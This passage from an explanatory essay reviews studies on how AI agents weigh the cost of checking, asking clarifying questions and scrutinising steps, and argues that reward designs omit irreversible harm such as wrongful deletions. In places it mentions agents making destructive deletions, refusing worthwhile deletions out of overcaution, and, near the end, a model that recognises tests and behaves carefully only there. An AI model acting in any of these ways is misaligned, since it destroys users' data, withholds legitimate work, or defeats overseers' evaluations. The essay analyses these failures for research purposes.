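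With the corrected figure in its prompt, the model searched more when the penalty for searching was low and less when it was high, but its reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching scored 0.213 and never searching scored 0.226, so most of the improvement over these fixed rules came from letting the model reason, even with poor estimates.

EnvProbe relied on uncorrected confidence, so this method might improve it. Fitting the curve requires many past cases with known outcomes, which are easy to get for trivia questions. But if 1% of deletions are wrong, a company with 1,000 past deletions has only about ten errors to learn from. That is too few to estimate separately how often an agent is wrong when it claims to be 99% sure and when it claims to be 99.9% sure.

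### Training on the cost of checks

In Ding and colleagues' third task, the agent answers a question about a data file, such as which user has the highest score, without knowing the file's format. Commas, semicolons or tabs may separate the columns, the file may use either of two quotation marks, and it may begin with a row that the agent has to skip. The agent can run a small test that reliably reveals one of these features, or run code that assumes a format and see whether it works. Both reduce the reward, and the relative size of the two reductions varies. The file's name gives hints. For example, a name containing "tsv" probably means tabs. Ding and colleagues built a tiny separate model to estimate format probabilities from the name.

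They also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever choices earned more.

| Agent | Small tests per file | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without odds | 2.67 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with odds | 2.51 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained, without odds | 2.13 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with odds | 1.98 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

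Training made the agent test less and answer more accurately. But the agent trained without the odds did not adjust its checking to the price. It always ran a small test before any code, even when running the code cost half as much as a test. The agent trained with the odds was more willing to run code first when code was cheap.

The adaptive agent beat the agent trained without odds by a statistically clear margin only when running code cost no more than a test. A fixed policy of using the odds and trying code first did about as well as the adaptive agent at every price except the highest. A developer who knows what checks will cost can therefore get most of the benefit from a well-chosen fixed rule. The adaptive agent is more useful when prices vary.

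Inaccurate odds were worse than no odds. When Ding and colleagues scrambled 40% of the predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 earned by the agent trained without odds. When the odds assigned 95% confidence to wrong formats, the reward fell to 0.203.

Ding and colleagues' reward at least accounted for the effort of checking. Rewarding only finished tasks gives an agent no reason to learn anything the tasks don't require, so it could plausibly teach agents to look too little. Liu and colleagues' results from text games are consistent with that. They designed 224 tasks to take agents past as many rooms and objects as possible, then asked 1,967 questions about the surroundings. If an agent's route had given it no chance to learn the answer, the correct response was that it couldn't know. GPT-5.1 still answered only 50% correctly, and adding a memory system to other models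 didn't consistently help.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents' low tendency to explore on their own is a main bottleneck. Their experiments compare existing models, so they show the habit but not whether training caused it. A model that finishes few tasks can also still understand its surroundings. Qwen3-32B finished half as many tasks as GPT-5.1, 34% against 69%, but answered 59% of the questions about its surroundings correctly. The scoring may explain part of this, because an agent that doesn't get far faces more questions whose correct answer is that it can't know.

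### Raising the stakes

Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent asks the user more questions when more is at stake. The same calculation applies to asking the user as to checking the environment. Their agent drafts several questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and values them by Raiffa and Schlaifer's method, using the language model's own estimates of what the user wants and how likely each answer is. If the value of the best question outweighs the burden of asking it, the agent asks it and repeats the process; otherwise, it makes its decision without asking anything more.

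Dong and colleagues used two guessing games to vary the stakes. Identifying an animal from a list of 100 earned 1 point, and identifying a patient's illness from a list of 15 earned 10. A question that raises the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points adds 0.02 points to the expected score in the animal game and 0.2 in the diagnosis game. If asking the question carries a penalty of 0.05 points, the agent should ask it only in the diagnosis game.

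One pair of games shows the intended behaviour. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. An agent that had to reach 90% confidence asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. In the diagnosis game, the 90% agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent continued to 13 questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

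Dong and colleagues picked that pair as an illustration, and the averages are harder to interpret because the two games differ in more than their stakes. GPT-4.1 asked about 12 questions per animal and eight per patient, probably because 100 animals take longer to tell apart than 15 illnesses. A cleaner test would vary only the reward, just as they varied only the penalty for each question. The table shows the average number of questions per task when that penalty was 0.01 points and when it was 0.05.

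| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing an animal | 11.8 → 11.5 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| Diagnosing a patient | 8.1 → 8.0 | 7.6 → 7.0 |
| Recommending a flight | 1.5 → 0.8 | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Shopping from a vague request | 3.0 → 1.7 | 2.2 → 1.2 |

The agent asked fewer questions in every case when the penalty for each question rose, though GPT-4.1 asked only slightly fewer in the two guessing games. A small change makes sense for diagnosis, because the benefit of a useful question far exceeds either penalty.

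Dong and colleagues compared their agent with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reports enough confidence. They picked the best setting for each simpler method after seeing the results, and report that their agent, which needs no such tuning, matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. When they raised the penalty per question further with Gemini, the agent lost to a simpler method at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 while an agent that never asked scored 0, so it kept asking when questions were no longer worth the penalty.

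The calculation depends on the model's probabilities, which were reasonably accurate in the animal game but less so in the illness game, where a right answer was worth more. The agent also chose from a fixed list of possible answers, which real users' requests seldom include.

### Asking in time

Even when an agent is right to ask a question, it can ask too late. Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about the goal of a task loses most of its value early on, while answers about other missing details stay useful longer. On the same tool-use benchmark, agents that learned which data to use 10% of the way through had a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, against 33% if they never learned it. Learning it halfway through gave them a 36% chance, and learning it 90% of the way through gave them 25%, which is worse than never learning it.

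Gulati and colleagues generalise from results like this that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their own software benchmark is a counterexample. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a task had a 71% chance of success, against 46% for agents that never learned it, possibly because an agent can undo earlier mistakes by rewriting its code.

They also observed when models ask questions without prompting, in 300 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. But on the office benchmark, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point, so the claim that models ask about goals too late relies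 on timing from other benchmarks.

Asking first is less important when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that takes this into account. Before deciding whether to ask, it simulates the user's answer to a question and the user's reaction to a finished result, and compares what it would gain from each. On ambiguous factual questions, the agent asked less when the simulated user could correct it, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested.

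In a second test, the agent planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. This supports having an agent estimate how useful a question would be over training it to ask questions in general, at least when a language model simulates the users.

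More thinking time alone didn't help. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort above the low setting. They think the model spent the extra effort composing a better answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question. Similarly, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B little in the box game until the prompt included the probabilities.

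### Choosing which steps to examine

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and adds a second model that decides which of its steps deserve more scrutiny. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) does this for coding agents. In what the paper calls verification, the agent proposes several alternative next actions and a model picks the one to run. Unlike a check, this gathers no new information about the environment, although one of the alternatives may itself be a read.

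A preliminary study applied this to MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, comparing five alternatives at the chosen steps. The cost is relative to the agent's cost without verification.

| Where the agent compared alternatives | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 times |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 times |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 times |
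| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 times |
| While fixing the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 times |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 times |
| While wrapping up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 times |

Verifying every step cost more than twice as much and solved about half a percentage point more tasks. If that gain is real, each additional solution cost nearly 200 times as much as an ordinary one. Verifying only the final steps solved at least as many tasks for much less money. But each result with verification comes from a single run, and repeated runs without verification varied by more than any of these differences in tasks solved. The results show that verifying every step is a poor use of money, but they can't establish which steps matter most.

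Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to choose the steps. It scores each action the agent proposes, based on the action's likely effect on the code and how far it would advance the task. If the score is high, the action runs; otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. To train it, they replayed competing actions from the same point in a task, recorded what each one did, and had GPT-5.6 grade them.

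With this model, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2% of the tasks instead of 75.5%, at 1.09 times the cost. Only 3.4% of its steps got the extra scrutiny. Each additional solution cost about four times as much as an ordinary one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions weren't in the training data, improved from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. The gains are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Zou and colleagues also treated the small model as free to run, and they chose its threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, so that result may be inflated.

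Training mostly made the small model check less often. Without training, the same model raised MiniMax-M2.7 to 76.9%, nearly as high as with training, but it examined 12.6% of the steps. Examining more steps with a trained model could also lower the agent's success rate. On the 202 tasks, the agent alone solved 68.5%. With one trained version, it solved 72.3% when the model examined about one step in 200, and 67.2% when it examined every step.

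This is the clearest evidence that a system can concentrate scrutiny where it is useful, but the small model estimates only whether an action will help finish the task, not how much harm a mistake would do. A deletion that looks like obvious progress would therefore get a high score and run without further scrutiny.

### When a wrong action does lasting harm

None of these five experiments on costs and timing includes an action that does irreversible harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of what can happen when an agent misreads a request, but the outcome reward in their tests is never below zero. A wrong guess scores zero in Ding and colleagues' tasks, and the totals Dong and colleagues report imply that it does in theirs too. Zou and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues count each task as solved or failed.

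With a loss of zero, the earlier formula gives a perfect check before a deletion no value, because a wrong deletion is no worse than leaving the volume alone. In these experiments, checks improve the score only by helping the agent find a better answer. An agent trained on such tasks learns that it may as well act, since a wrong action scores no worse than no action.

Adding a loss for wrong commitments can change the best strategy. In the box game where B had a 68% chance and each check reduced the reward by 80%, the agent did best by committing immediately. If a wrong commitment also carried a loss of ten times the prize, committing to B would lose 2.52 times the prize on average, while checking boxes until certain would gain about 0.15 times the prize. Checking until certain is better once the loss from a mistake exceeds about 1.7 times the prize, and the loss from a wrong deletion can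 be thousands of times the value of the clean-up.

Some of the studies of gates include harmful actions, and Ji and colleagues varied how much damage an action could do. But their test measures how strict a gate becomes, not whether an agent looks more carefully when the possible damage is greater.

Developers could put losses into training, but disasters are too rare to learn from at their natural rate. If an agent practises on 30,000 deletions, 1% of them are wrong, and one wrong deletion in 100 destroys live data, the agent would encounter about three disasters. The developer could create a hundred times as many by attaching dummy live services to volumes called "test", but the agent would then overestimate the danger in real work a hundredfold. With the earlier figures, this would add only two five-cent checks per deletion, but it would also make the agent refuse many deletions that are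 worth making.

Ding and colleagues' method suggests a way around this, because their agent is given the odds and trained to use them. A developer could train an agent on many combinations of odds and losses, including extreme ones, then state realistic figures in the prompt once the agent is doing real work. The figures could come from a source such as a provider's records of deletions that customers undid, but the agent would do badly if they gave high odds to the wrong outcome. The agent would also have to behave the same way outside training. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes showed awareness of being in a test, and an agent that can recognise a dummy service might check carefully only there.
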